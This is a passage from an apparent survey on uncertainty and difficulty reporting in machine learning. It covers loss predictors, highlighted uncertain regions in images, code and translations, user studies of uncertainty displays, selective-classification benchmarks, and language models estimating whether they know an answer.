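There is still a reason to expect little from a second head on a well-trained classifier. Suppose the last layer of a yes-or-no classifier takes a weighted sum of its features, and training minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The average loss then changes with the weight on feature r at the rate E[(p − y)r], where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the true class is "yes" and 0 otherwise. At the best weights this rate is zero, so the model's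 errors cancel when weighted by any single feature, at least on the training data. A second head that reads the same features has to find a more complicated pattern, or one that the last layer missed because of limited training. This may be part of why the loss heads in the ImageNet benchmark added so little to the ordinary probabilities.

### Errors that don't change the expected loss

The theorem has a limitation where H′(p) = 0, which for squared loss and cross-entropy happens at p = 1/2. This is why self-entropy is exact for a predictor that always outputs 1/2, and even a loss predictor that could identify every subgroup would have no advantage over self-entropy.

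Errors in predictions near 1/2 are also hard to detect this way. If p = 0.55 and the true probability is 0.95, the expected squared loss is 0.2075, of which 0.16 is weakness. The self-entropy is 0.2475, so a loss predictor has to detect a gap of only 0.04. Solving the identity for the true probability is risky here too, because the slope is −0.1 and dividing by it multiplies any mistake in the estimated loss by ten.

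The blind spot depends on the choice of loss. If the loss is a count of errors, the same model predicts "yes" with an estimated error rate of 45%, while the actual rate is 5%, so the weakness is easy to find. A developer auditing a model for hidden weaknesses could therefore train one loss predictor on squared loss and another on whether the model's answer was right.

### Tasks without a self-entropy

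Many networks don't output probabilities for complete answers, so they have no self-entropy to compare with a loss predictor. Gollakota and colleagues point to the Segment Anything Model, a widely used network that outlines objects in pictures. It has a second output that predicts how well each outline matches the true one, measured by intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them.

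Separate probabilities for each pixel wouldn't determine the expected IoU. Suppose the network outlines the 100 pixels of a cup's body but leaves out 100 pixels that may be its handle, each with a probability of 1/2. If either all or none of those pixels belong to the cup, the IoU is 0.5 or 1, and the average is 0.75. If each pixel belongs independently of the others, the cup has about 150 pixels, and the IoU is about 0.67. A loss predictor that has learned that a handle's pixels tend to belong together therefore adds information that the separate probabilities lack, even if they are all correct.

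The same is true of Kang and colleagues' colouring networks, which output one colour per pixel with no indication of how widely the true colours might vary. A second head could supply that information, but if it reflected only ambiguity, it would not show how to correct the colours. Yoo and Kweon's results fit this difference, since their second head improved on entropy more for detecting objects and locating body parts than for classification.

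Some classifiers output only a decision, without a probability. Gollakota and colleagues show that the theory still applies to them if no fixed relabelling, such as changing every "cat" to "dog", would lower their loss. The observed frequencies of the true labels among inputs given the same decision can then replace the missing probabilities.

### Observers with extra information

A loss predictor can also have an advantage because it receives information that the model doesn't. Suppose an employee at the branch knows the facts that separate group A from group B, but the bank's model never receives them. The employee can predict the losses of 0.13 and 0.29, and the model fails multicalibration for those two groups. But 0.7 is the best prediction anyone could make from the model's input. By the definitions used here, the whole loss of 0.21 is ambiguity, and the employee's advantage doesn't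 mean the model has a weakness.

The employee's knowledge is still valuable, because adding it to the input would lower the average loss to 0.17. To do this, a developer would have to collect another fact about each customer, since further training on the existing facts wouldn't help.

External representations may or may not give the loss predictor information that the model lacks. If a second network computes its features from the same photograph, they add no information about the input, so an advantage based on them exposes a weakness in the first network. If the features come from a caption that includes the word "red", the loss predictor may predict a large error on a car that appears grey in the photograph, even though the colouring network had no way to avoid that error. A developer therefore needs to check that the loss predictor used no information beyond the model's own input before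 interpreting an advantage as a weakness.

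## Showing people which parts are difficult

A loss predictor gives one number for a whole input, so it doesn't show which part of a photograph is hard. The argument for transparency also assumes that observers can understand a model's flags. Testing this assumption requires experiments in which people see the flags and act on them.

### Regions that fit two classes

Most methods for explaining an image classifier highlight the regions that contributed most to its answer. On photographs of birds, the highlight often covers most of the bird and looks much the same for every likely species. In the 2019 conference paper *Deliberative Explanations*, Wang and Vasconcelos instead highlight regions that support two classes at once. They call each region, together with its two classes, an "insecurity". Neither class has to be the network's answer for the whole picture. For example, in a photograph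 that their classifier labelled as a pelagic cormorant, one insecurity covers black legs and a fan-shaped tail, which fit both the common raven and the white-necked raven.

The method has four steps:

1. For each class, a program computes an attribution map, which estimates how much each location in the picture contributes to that class's probability. The simplest version multiplies the network's internal features at a location by the rate at which the probability changes with them.
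2. The program computes the same kind of map for a difficulty score.
3. At each location, it lists the three classes with the highest attributions, chosen from the network's top five answers. It then collects every pair of classes that share a list somewhere in the picture.
4. For each pair, it multiplies the two class maps and the difficulty map, and keeps the locations where the product exceeds a threshold.

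Suppose the maps for California gull, herring gull and difficulty have values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 on a bird's belly. Their product is 0.28. On the beak, the values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the product is only 0.045 because the beak is weak evidence for herring gull. A threshold of 0.2 keeps the belly and drops the beak.

The three maps are multiplied, so a location disappears if any one of them is wrongly zero there. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can happen, using a unit in a network that estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain adds 0.9 to the unit's input, and pain that worsens with breathing subtracts 1. The sum is negative, so the unit outputs zero, and a small change to either symptom leaves the output at zero. A method based on rates of change therefore gives both symptoms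 no importance, although each mattered. In networks trained on tables of data, an average of 49% of neurons had conflicts that such methods miss. If image classifiers behave similarly, the explanation could omit a region because its evidence for and against a class cancels, even though such conflicting evidence is a plausible source of difficulty.

### Three difficulty scores

Wang and Vasconcelos compared three scores for the difficulty map. The hesitancy score is one minus the highest class probability. The entropy score measures how evenly the probabilities fₖ are spread over C classes:

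s = −(1 / log C) · Σ fₖ log fₖ

For example, with four classes, the probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) both have a hesitancy of 0.5, but their entropy scores are 0.50 and 0.90. The third score, hardness, comes from a separate predictor trained alongside the classifier to estimate how hard each picture is for the classifier.

The researchers checked the regions using ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They treated an object as ambiguous between two kinds of scene if it appears often in both, as walls do in bedrooms and living rooms. They measured the overlap (IoU) between each flagged region and the matching object, with thresholds that let the region cover 10% to 50% of the picture. The table gives averages in percent over three runs.

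| Difficulty map | Average overlap | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitancy | 21.79 | 0.03 |
| Entropy | 20.73 | 0.09 |
| Hardness | 23.80 | 0.19 |
| None | 23.33 | 0.82 |

Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that a difficulty score should not come from the classifier's own probabilities. Both scores based on those probabilities did worse than using no difficulty map. The case for having a difficulty map at all looks weaker, since leaving it out (last row) lowered the overlap by 0.47, which is less than the spread between runs. On a second dataset, of birds, leaving out the map gave the worst results of the variants they compared, so the map may be more useful there.

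The effect may be small because the researchers explained only the 100 test pictures with the highest difficulty scores, so all the pictures were already hard. If they picked the top 100 separately for each score, some of the difference between the rows comes from using different pictures.

The overlap is also hard to interpret because it depends partly on the size of the regions. With the hardness score, it rose from 8.63 when regions covered 10% of the picture to 38.29 when they covered 50%. If an object fills 40% of a picture, a random tenth of the picture has an overlap of about 8.7% with it, and a random half about 28.6%. The ADE20K results table has no row for random regions. On the birds, where the measure was precision, random regions scored about 20% and all the methods did much better.

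The overlap also doesn't depend on the classifier's mistakes. A wall counts as ambiguous because it appears in both bedrooms and living rooms, even if the classifier never confuses the two.

### Do people recognise the ambiguity?

Wang and Vasconcelos then showed flagged regions and random crops of the same size to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each image appeared beside example pictures from five classes, and the workers had to pick the two classes that the algorithm had named. They picked the algorithm's pair for 51.9% of the flagged regions and 26.3% of the random crops.

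Someone choosing two of the five classes at random would find the pair one time in ten. The workers did better than that even with random crops, perhaps because they could rule out some of the other birds by colour. They agreed with one another on the pair for 59.4% of flagged regions and 33.7% of random crops, so the algorithm came fairly close to the level of agreement between people.

People can therefore look at a flagged region and recognise which classes it might belong to. This supports the second premise of the transparency argument, but it isn't evidence that these regions cause the network's mistakes. Testing that would require changing the region, for example by replacing an ambiguous tail with a distinctive one, and checking whether the network's wrong answers became right.

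The test also favours flags that mark ambiguous features over flags that expose a network's own weaknesses. Several species of gull have a white belly, so neither a person nor a network can name the species from the belly alone. But if a network confuses gulls with ravens because of the rocks behind them, a worker who saw only the rocks would have no reason to pick those two birds. The test would count that flag as a failure, even though it exposed a real weakness. A developer looking for weaknesses might learn more from the flags that puzzle people, but would need to check each one against the network's behaviour because some will be errors in the maps.

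### Following a model's requests

Participants in Cho and colleagues' test of GuidingPainter had less to do, since they only had to supply colours. They worked faster with GuidingPainter than with the point-based network and rated it more convenient, at 4.07 out of 5 compared with 3.14. They also rated its finished anime pictures higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.15. The ratings were close for the web comic, at 4.07 for GuidingPainter and 3.93 for the point-based network, and almost the same for faces, at 3.81 and 3.85.

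The participants had about a minute per picture and no original to copy, and were told to make the colours look natural. Any plausible colour would do, so they had no errors to anticipate. To test whether the regions help people understand the model, researchers could ask people which parts the network would colour wrongly without hints, and compare the guesses of those shown the ranked regions with the guesses of those shown only the sketch.

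### Marked code

Program code allows a stricter test because a missed mistake can make the program fail. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues studied 30 programmers at a large technology company. (The study of birds is by a different Vasconcelos, Nuno.) Each programmer had up to ten minutes to correct each of three flawed pieces of code written by Codex, a language model for programming.

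One piece had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens (words or fragments of code) to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694. The third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find those, the researchers had six other programmers correct each piece of code beforehand, then highlighted whatever at least four of them had edited. The two kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text in total, and the researchers randomised which piece of code came with which kind.

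| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlights based on the model's own probabilities gave no measurable benefit. Highlights on likely edits saved time compared with probability-based highlights, but the saving compared with no highlights was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the effect on speed, since 70% of programmers ran out of time with no highlights, 70% with probability-based highlights, and 44% with highlights on likely edits.

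The probabilities failed because they were low where the choice of word was ambiguous. When a program needs a new variable, many names would work equally well, so each has a low probability, and a programmer who reads the highlight as a warning will inspect a name that works. Codex also gave low probabilities to words such as "if" and "return", where a new part of the program begins. The highlights did not mark some plain errors, such as when Codex named a function "is_ugly" in a task that required "isUgly".

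Vasconcelos and colleagues also checked whether the highlights changed what people did. Programmers left 73.9% of the low-probability tokens unchanged when the highlights were visible, and 76.8% of the same tokens when they weren't. For the tokens marked as likely edits, the figures were 35.3% and 53.5%. People evidently didn't change code just because it was highlighted, but acted much more on highlights that marked plausible mistakes.

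The useful highlights, however, came from people who had already corrected exactly the same code, not from Codex reporting what it found difficult. A programmer would not normally have this information. The study therefore shows that good highlights can help, but that highlights based on raw probabilities did not.

Even good highlights may lead programmers to trust them too much. One task contained an extra "0". Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the program would still fail in a rare case that they didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw the "0" highlighted submitted this incomplete repair, compared with two of eleven without highlights and three of ten with low-probability highlights. The three who saw the "0" highlighted were also faster, averaging 6.84 minutes compared with 7.53 and 9.05 in the other two groups. These numbers are far too small to tell whether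 the highlights had this effect, and Vasconcelos and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive.

### Marks for translators

Professional translators often correct a machine's draft, and highlights could direct them to its errors. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with 42 professionals, using medical abstracts and social media posts translated from English into Italian or Dutch. Six corrected drafts in advance, 24 took part in the main experiment, and 12 judged the results.

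The main experiment had four conditions, with three translators per condition in each language. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, which the researchers measured by running the model ten times with random parts switched off and recording how much its word probabilities varied. The third saw highlights from a detector trained on human annotations of errors. The fourth saw highlights on text that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, which served as a best case.

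A high rate of edits in highlighted text could mean that the text had real problems, or only that translators felt obliged to change whatever was highlighted. To find out which, Sarti and colleagues compared each set of highlights with the edits made by translators who had seen no highlights. The table gives the share of highlighted text that translators changed.

| Source of highlights | Italian, visible | Italian, hidden | Dutch, visible | Dutch, hidden |
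|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | – | 6% | – | 16% |
| Model's uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| Trained detector | 28% | 14% | 24% | 28% |
| Earlier translators | 37% | 18% | 26% | 28% |

The "hidden" columns show that the model's uncertainty found text that needed attention. Translators who saw no highlights changed 11% of that text in Italian and 22% in Dutch, compared with 5% and 14% of the text overall. The trained detector was not significantly better than the uncertainty at predicting the edits that translators made with the highlights visible. The uncertainty did better than Codex's probabilities, perhaps because variation between runs filters out some of the cases where several words would be acceptable, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

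Highlights affected Italian and Dutch translators differently. Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much text overall as those who didn't. Dutch translators who saw them edited about a third less than those who didn't, and concentrated their changes inside the highlights. They may have avoided needless changes, or they may have paid less attention to text without highlights.

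No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to their speed in a later round without them. With highlights, two-thirds worked more slowly on the medical texts, some taking twice as long, and the same proportion worked faster on social media posts, by up to three times. The researchers suggest that translators stop to check doubtful medical terms but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

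Overall ratings of translation quality hardly differed between conditions. But the researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, for example by deleting a "not" or replacing the name of an enzyme, and translators who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than those who didn't. Only the highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages.

That success probably overstates how well a model can flag its own mistakes. The planted errors were words the model had not chosen, so it would tend to give them unusual probabilities. When a model writes a wrong word itself, it has often given that word a high probability, so there may be little uncertainty to detect.

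Most of the translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed, which is hard to reconcile with the changes in their edits. One complained that the highlights were "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some stopped relying on them after noticing errors that were not highlighted. Only one of the six who saw the best-case highlights said they made the work faster and easier. Accuracy alone may therefore not be enough for professionals to trust the highlights.

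### Marks in a chatbot's answers

Highlights may affect people who ask a chatbot medical questions differently, because they often can't recognise a mistake when they look at it, whereas programmers and translators usually can. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before giving their own answers.

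Everyone saw the same answers, but the researchers divided the participants into four groups with different displays:

- no uncertainty at all
- one percentage for the whole answer, stated by the model
- a diagram of the argument, with a percentage stated by the model for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

The shading made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays didn't raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less checking outside the chat. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

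Half of the model's answers were wrong, so the extra agreement was not a benefit. People may have taken the unshaded words as verified, although a model can write a false sentence in which every word is probable. The diagram may have had a similar effect by giving people something to inspect instead of an outside source. Both displays were meant to encourage caution, but they seem to have increased reliance on the model. Villavicencio and colleagues attribute the differences to how finely each display divided the answer, but the displays also differed in appearance and in the source of their numbers, and any of these could be the cause.

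Shading single words also doesn't match how people question a text. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to read long answers from a language model and highlight anything they doubted. Some highlighted a date or a technical term, and others a whole sentence or passage. One reader noticed that a text described an object as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Either date might look fine alone, so shading single words can't show that the problem is the conflict between them.

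Mei and colleagues used these findings to build a tool that groups doubtful content into items, ranks them by priority, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do next. In a study comparing it with ordinary confidence cues, 18 people used both to check long answers when they could verify only a limited amount. With the tool, they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and reported a lower workload. A ranked list makes sense when there is no time to check everything, and it resembles the order in which GuidingPainter requests colours. However, both versions displayed some form of uncertainty, so the study does not show whether either is better than plain text.

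## Telling a better report from a better predictor

Researchers often test reports of difficulty automatically. In selective prediction, a program gives the model's answer only on inputs that the report rates as easy enough, and withholds it on the rest, for example by passing doubtful X-rays to a doctor. (C. K. Chow gave a character-recognition system the option to abstain in 1957.) A model that makes fewer mistakes overall will also make fewer among the answers the program gives, even if its report is useless, so a low error rate on those answers doesn't show that the report is good.

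Coverage is the share of inputs answered, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers the coverage and, if the report is good, the risk. Plotting the risk at every coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. A user who can tolerate a 5% error rate can use the curve to find what share of inputs the system can answer.

Suppose three models each receive 100 inputs. Model A gets 80 right and model B gets 90 right, and both flag inputs at random. Model C gets 80 right and rates every input it gets wrong as harder than every input it gets right.

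| Coverage | Risk of A | Risk of B | Risk of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all coverages | 20% | 10% | 2.1% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

B has half the error rate of A at every coverage, although neither report carries any information. At 90% coverage, B also has a lower error rate than C, whose report is perfect.

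AUROC avoids this mistake but allows another, which Jaeger and colleagues illustrate with a classifier of apes and bears in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Many methods change how the classifier trains, and therefore which answers it gets wrong. Suppose a new training method makes ten of B's correct answers wrong and rates those ten as the most difficult. Half of the 20 errors now rank above every correct answer and the other half still rank at random, so the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But if a user rejects the ten answers rated most difficult, ten of the remaining 90 are wrong, a risk of 11.1%, compared with B's original 10%.

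Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average risk over all coverages. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, chose AUROC instead because they wanted to assess the report separately from the predictor's accuracy. An ensemble, which averages the answers of several networks, usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its risk-coverage curve is lower even if its report is no better. The average risk is suitable for a hospital choosing a complete system. Testing whether a model can identify which inputs it finds hard requires a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, preferably with the predictor's answers held fixed.

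### Where the gains of trained abstention come from

Several methods train a classifier to decide when not to answer. SelectiveNet adds an output that accepts or rejects each input, and a third output that trains on the main task with every input. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains that the third output is meant to stop the shared layers from specialising in the easy inputs. Deep Gamblers adds an extra class that means "no answer" and uses that class's probability as the report. Self-adaptive training adds the same class and also uses a running average of the network's own predictions in the loss. All three methods affect what the classifier learns, so they can change its answers as well as its report.

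*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) claims relative improvements of up to 50% over other methods. The usual baseline, softmax response, trains an ordinary classifier and rejects the answers with the lowest top probability. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test pictures, self-adaptive training had a risk of 1.93% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for the baseline. But the baseline figures came from an earlier paper, which used a less accurate network. That network misclassified 6.79% of all test pictures, compared with 6.05% for the self-adaptive network.

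| | Class probability | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 10,000 pictures | 679 | 612 | 605 |
| Errors among the 9,000 accepted | 260 | 197 | 174 |
| Errors among the 1,000 rejected | 419 | 415 | 431 |

Self-adaptive training left 86 fewer errors among the accepted answers than the baseline did. Its classifier made 74 fewer errors overall, so better selection accounts for only about 12. Deep Gamblers caught slightly fewer errors than the baseline, so its whole advantage came from the classifier. This count slightly understates how well the trained reports select, because finding 431 errors out of 605 is harder than finding 419 out of 679. The same calculation isn't possible for SelectiveNet, which had a risk of 2.43% at 90% coverage. Its listed error rate at full coverage and the margin of error are both identical to the baseline's, so the figures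 probably come from the same ordinary network.

A cleaner test keeps the trained network and changes only how answers are chosen for rejection. A classifier with an abstention output still produces ordinary class probabilities, so a researcher can ignore the extra output and reject the answers with the lowest top probability. Researchers who tried this in 2022 found that selecting by class probability worked better by a significant margin, at every coverage and on every dataset they tried. They concluded that the earlier methods had done well because their training produced a better classifier, not because of the trained selection output.

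*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes the same swap among its 18 methods. In one set of its results, at 90% coverage, self-adaptive training had a risk of 7.3% with its own abstention output and 6.7% with class probabilities, while an ordinary classifier with class probabilities had a risk of 6.4%. At 85% coverage, the three figures were 6.1%, 5.3% and 5.1%. The margins of error are about half a percentage point, so the order of these methods is uncertain, but the figures show no sign that the special training improved either the classifier or the report.

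### A baseline that is hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues widened the comparison to methods from several fields that had rarely tested against one another. They used six image collections: wildlife photographs (iWildCam), slides of tissue that may contain tumours (CAMELYON), ImageNet pictures grouped into broad classes (BREEDS), house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Besides ordinary test pictures, they included three kinds of shift, meaning a change from the training data:

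- corruptions, with 15 types at five strengths
- unfamiliar versions of known classes, such as a new breed of ape
- classes that were missing from training altogether

For each collection, every method used the same network design and training procedure, apart from a few settings tuned for each method. The table gives the average risk on ordinary test pictures, multiplied by 1,000, so 62.3 means 6.23% of accepted answers were wrong on average. Dropout averaging takes the mean probabilities from 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. The last column gives results for DeVries and Taylor's c, which comes from the classifier that is penalized for using hints.

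| Pictures | Class probability | With dropout averaging | Deep Gamblers training, dropout averaging | Deep Gamblers' abstention score | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 101 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 7.05 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.29 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
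| House numbers | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.63 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

Deep Gamblers shows the same pattern as the swap. Selecting by its class probabilities gave a lower risk than selecting by its abstention score on five of the six collections. The comparison isn't exact, because the abstention score comes from a single run and the settings differed. The training itself still seems to have helped a little, since the same dropout averaging did worse on four collections without it.

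The hint-based c did well on CIFAR-10, where DeVries and Taylor had developed it, and badly almost everywhere else. Counting all the shifts, it beat plain class probability in only four settings, all with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or house numbers. On tumour slides, its average risk was more than three times that of class probability. We can't tell from average risk alone whether c ranked the slides poorly or the extra training made the classifier worse.

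Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats class probability, with or without dropout averaging, across a realistic range of failures, though some do better on particular ones. ConfidNet adds a network that predicts how much probability the classifier gives the true class. On the tumour slides its risk was 5.04, half that of plain class probability. It kept a small lead under shift, at 132 against 143, but its risk on ordinary iWildCam pictures was 143, more than twice that of plain class probability. A method that measures how far an input lies from the training data was among the best at detecting classes from a completely different context, but did much worse on milder shifts. This makes it hard to choose a report in advance, because the kind of failure to come is usually unknown.

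Whether ConfidNet beats dropout averaging also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, as its inventors had reported, which means it was better at finding the classifier's errors. But dropout averaging made the classifier more accurate, and it had the lower average risk on both datasets (5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10, and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100).

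The study also included two measures meant to separate ambiguity from weakness. Expected entropy, the average uncertainty within each dropout run, should rise with ambiguity. Mutual information, which measures how much the runs disagree, should rise when the network lacks knowledge, so it should work best on unfamiliar classes. But on iWildCam pictures from classes missing from training, selecting by mutual information gave a higher average risk (218) than selecting by expected entropy (175). High disagreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that an error comes from weakness.

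A careless baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network that classified 98.76% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, often with probabilities so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The rounded answers tie, so they can't be ranked against each other. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 without changing the network.

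Bernhardt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing nine scores on six collections of medical images: colon tissue, kidney cells, CT slices of organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and photographs of retinas. No score consistently beat the top class probability at finding errors, although several were known for good calibration or for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The two benchmarks share only a few methods and use different measures, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence about image classifiers. The individual medical results vary in reliability because the test sets differ in size. The retina set had 42,670 photographs, but the ultrasound set had only about 156 images and therefore few errors for comparing scores.

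Class probability is also not always the best use of a classifier's outputs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* points out that class probability depends on the scale of the raw scores, the numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Suppose the raw scores for three classes are 2, 1 and −5 on one picture, and 2, 0.6 and 0.6 on another. The top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.67, so the first picture looks easier. Tripling all the scores leaves both answers unchanged but raises the top probabilities to 0.95 and 0.97, so the second picture now looks easier. The margin, or gap between the two highest raw scores, is larger for the second picture at either scale. The paper proposes reports based on such margins, which, like class probability, need no trained abstention output.

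### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot ask why real reports fall short of a perfect one. Let a be the model's accuracy on all inputs and c the coverage (not DeVries and Taylor's confidence). If every correct answer ranks ahead of every error, the accepted answers are all correct as long as c is at most a. Beyond that, their accuracy is a/c. The gap is the difference between this ideal and the accuracy the model actually reaches at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on the gap with four parts, and add a fifth for practical problems:

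1. ambiguity among the accepted inputs
2. the classifier's shortfall compared with the best possible classifier on those inputs
3. ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs
4. chance variation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test inputs
5. incomplete training and shifts in the data

The bank's model from the loan example predicts that every customer will repay, with a probability of 0.7. In group A 90% of customers repay, and in group B 50% do. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranking would accept only customers who repay, so all its accepted predictions would be right. But the model gives everyone the same probability, so the program has to choose half of them at random. Its accuracy on accepted predictions is 70%, which is 30 percentage points below that of the perfect ranking. Accepting only group A would raise the accuracy to 90%, so 20 of those points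 are ranking error. The other 10 come from ambiguity within group A.

Rabanser and Papernot's limit for this case is 50 points. They measure ambiguity among the customers the program accepted, half of whom belong to group B, which gives 30 points instead of 10. This gives a valid upper limit, but the parts overlap, so they aren't shares of the gap. They also caution that the parts interact, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to a single cause.

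In their experiments, ambiguity and less powerful networks both widened the gap considerably. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy at each coverage was lower for pictures whose labels people disagreed about. On CIFAR-100 and photographs of car models, a simple network had a larger gap than more powerful ones. The gap also grew as they corrupted the pictures more heavily.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, made the probabilities much better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged, because it barely alters their order. Self-adaptive training narrowed the gap slightly, and averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most. Rabanser and Papernot credit the narrowing to better ranking. They also suggest collecting repeated labels to reduce ambiguity. Repeated labels can remove annotators' mistakes, but not ambiguity like that of the grey car.

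Part of the improvement from larger networks and ensembles may simply be higher accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot summarise the gap by its average over all coverages. With random flags the average risk is 1 − a, and with a perfect ranking it is 1 − a + a ln a, so the average gap is

(1 − a) − (1 − a + a ln a) = −a ln a

This is 17.9 points for model A and 9.5 for model B, although their reports are equally useless. Subtracting the perfect curve therefore doesn't remove the more accurate model's advantage. The result for temperature scaling avoids this problem because dividing the raw scores doesn't change any of the answers.

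### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of a trained report needs three scores on the same inputs: the report, the class probabilities of the same network, and the class probabilities of a matching network trained without the report. Comparing the two sets of probabilities shows how training with the report changed the predictor. Comparing the report with its own network's probabilities shows what the report adds. The 2022 swap included the second comparison, and Jaeger and colleagues came close to making both for Deep Gamblers. DeVries and Taylor made neither, so the advantage of c on unfamiliar pictures could come partly from better class probabilities in the network that produced it.

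For a network that asks questions, the equivalent control is a random question whose reply carries as much information as the reply to the network's own question. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used a similar control for their hints, but Kang and colleagues did not use one for the asking network's questions.

Plain class probability was a baseline in both benchmarks and in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments. *Self-Adaptive Training* included the same baseline, but on a less accurate network. A baseline should have the same network design, data and training time as the method it is compared with, and enough numerical precision to avoid ties.

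Accuracy and ranking also need separate figures. Jaeger and colleagues reported both alongside the average risk. DeVries and Taylor gave classification error separately, but mainly tested the ranking on unfamiliar pictures. Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC as a main measure. AUROC works well for scores from one fixed classifier, but ensembles and some other methods they tested require different classifiers, so the AUROC values for these methods come from different sets of errors.

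## Language models that report what they find hard

For image classifiers, the top class probability was a hard baseline to beat. A language model has no equally simple baseline, because it writes its answer a word at a time and many wordings can express the same fact. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model asked for the first US president. The model might write "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and it has to split its probability between the two, so a low probability for either wording doesn't mean the model is uncertain about the fact.

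Lettered options remove the problem, since the model only has to choose a letter. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities in that format. But most questions people ask have no lettered options, so researchers have looked for other ways for a model to report difficulty. A model can estimate its chance of success before it answers, state a confidence along with the answer, mark doubtful words in the answer, or write questions it is likely to get wrong.

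### An estimate before the answer

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added a second head to a language model and trained it to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They call this estimate P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

To make the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times with some randomness. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The head reads the model's features at the last word of the question and outputs a probability q. Under cross-entropy, its loss on this question is

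−20 log q − 10 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 2/3. The best estimate is therefore the share of attempts that succeed. The head is a loss predictor, and its target is the model's error rate on the question.

The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. The AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions that the model usually gets right from the rest. The second column comes from a head trained on the first four tasks together.

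| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A head trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well but gave inaccurate probabilities for them. Its squared score on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for a head also trained on arithmetic. On the last-word task, the trivia-only head gave low estimates to almost everything. The school maths problems were new to both heads, and the head also trained on arithmetic did better on them, so varied training seems to help with unfamiliar tasks.

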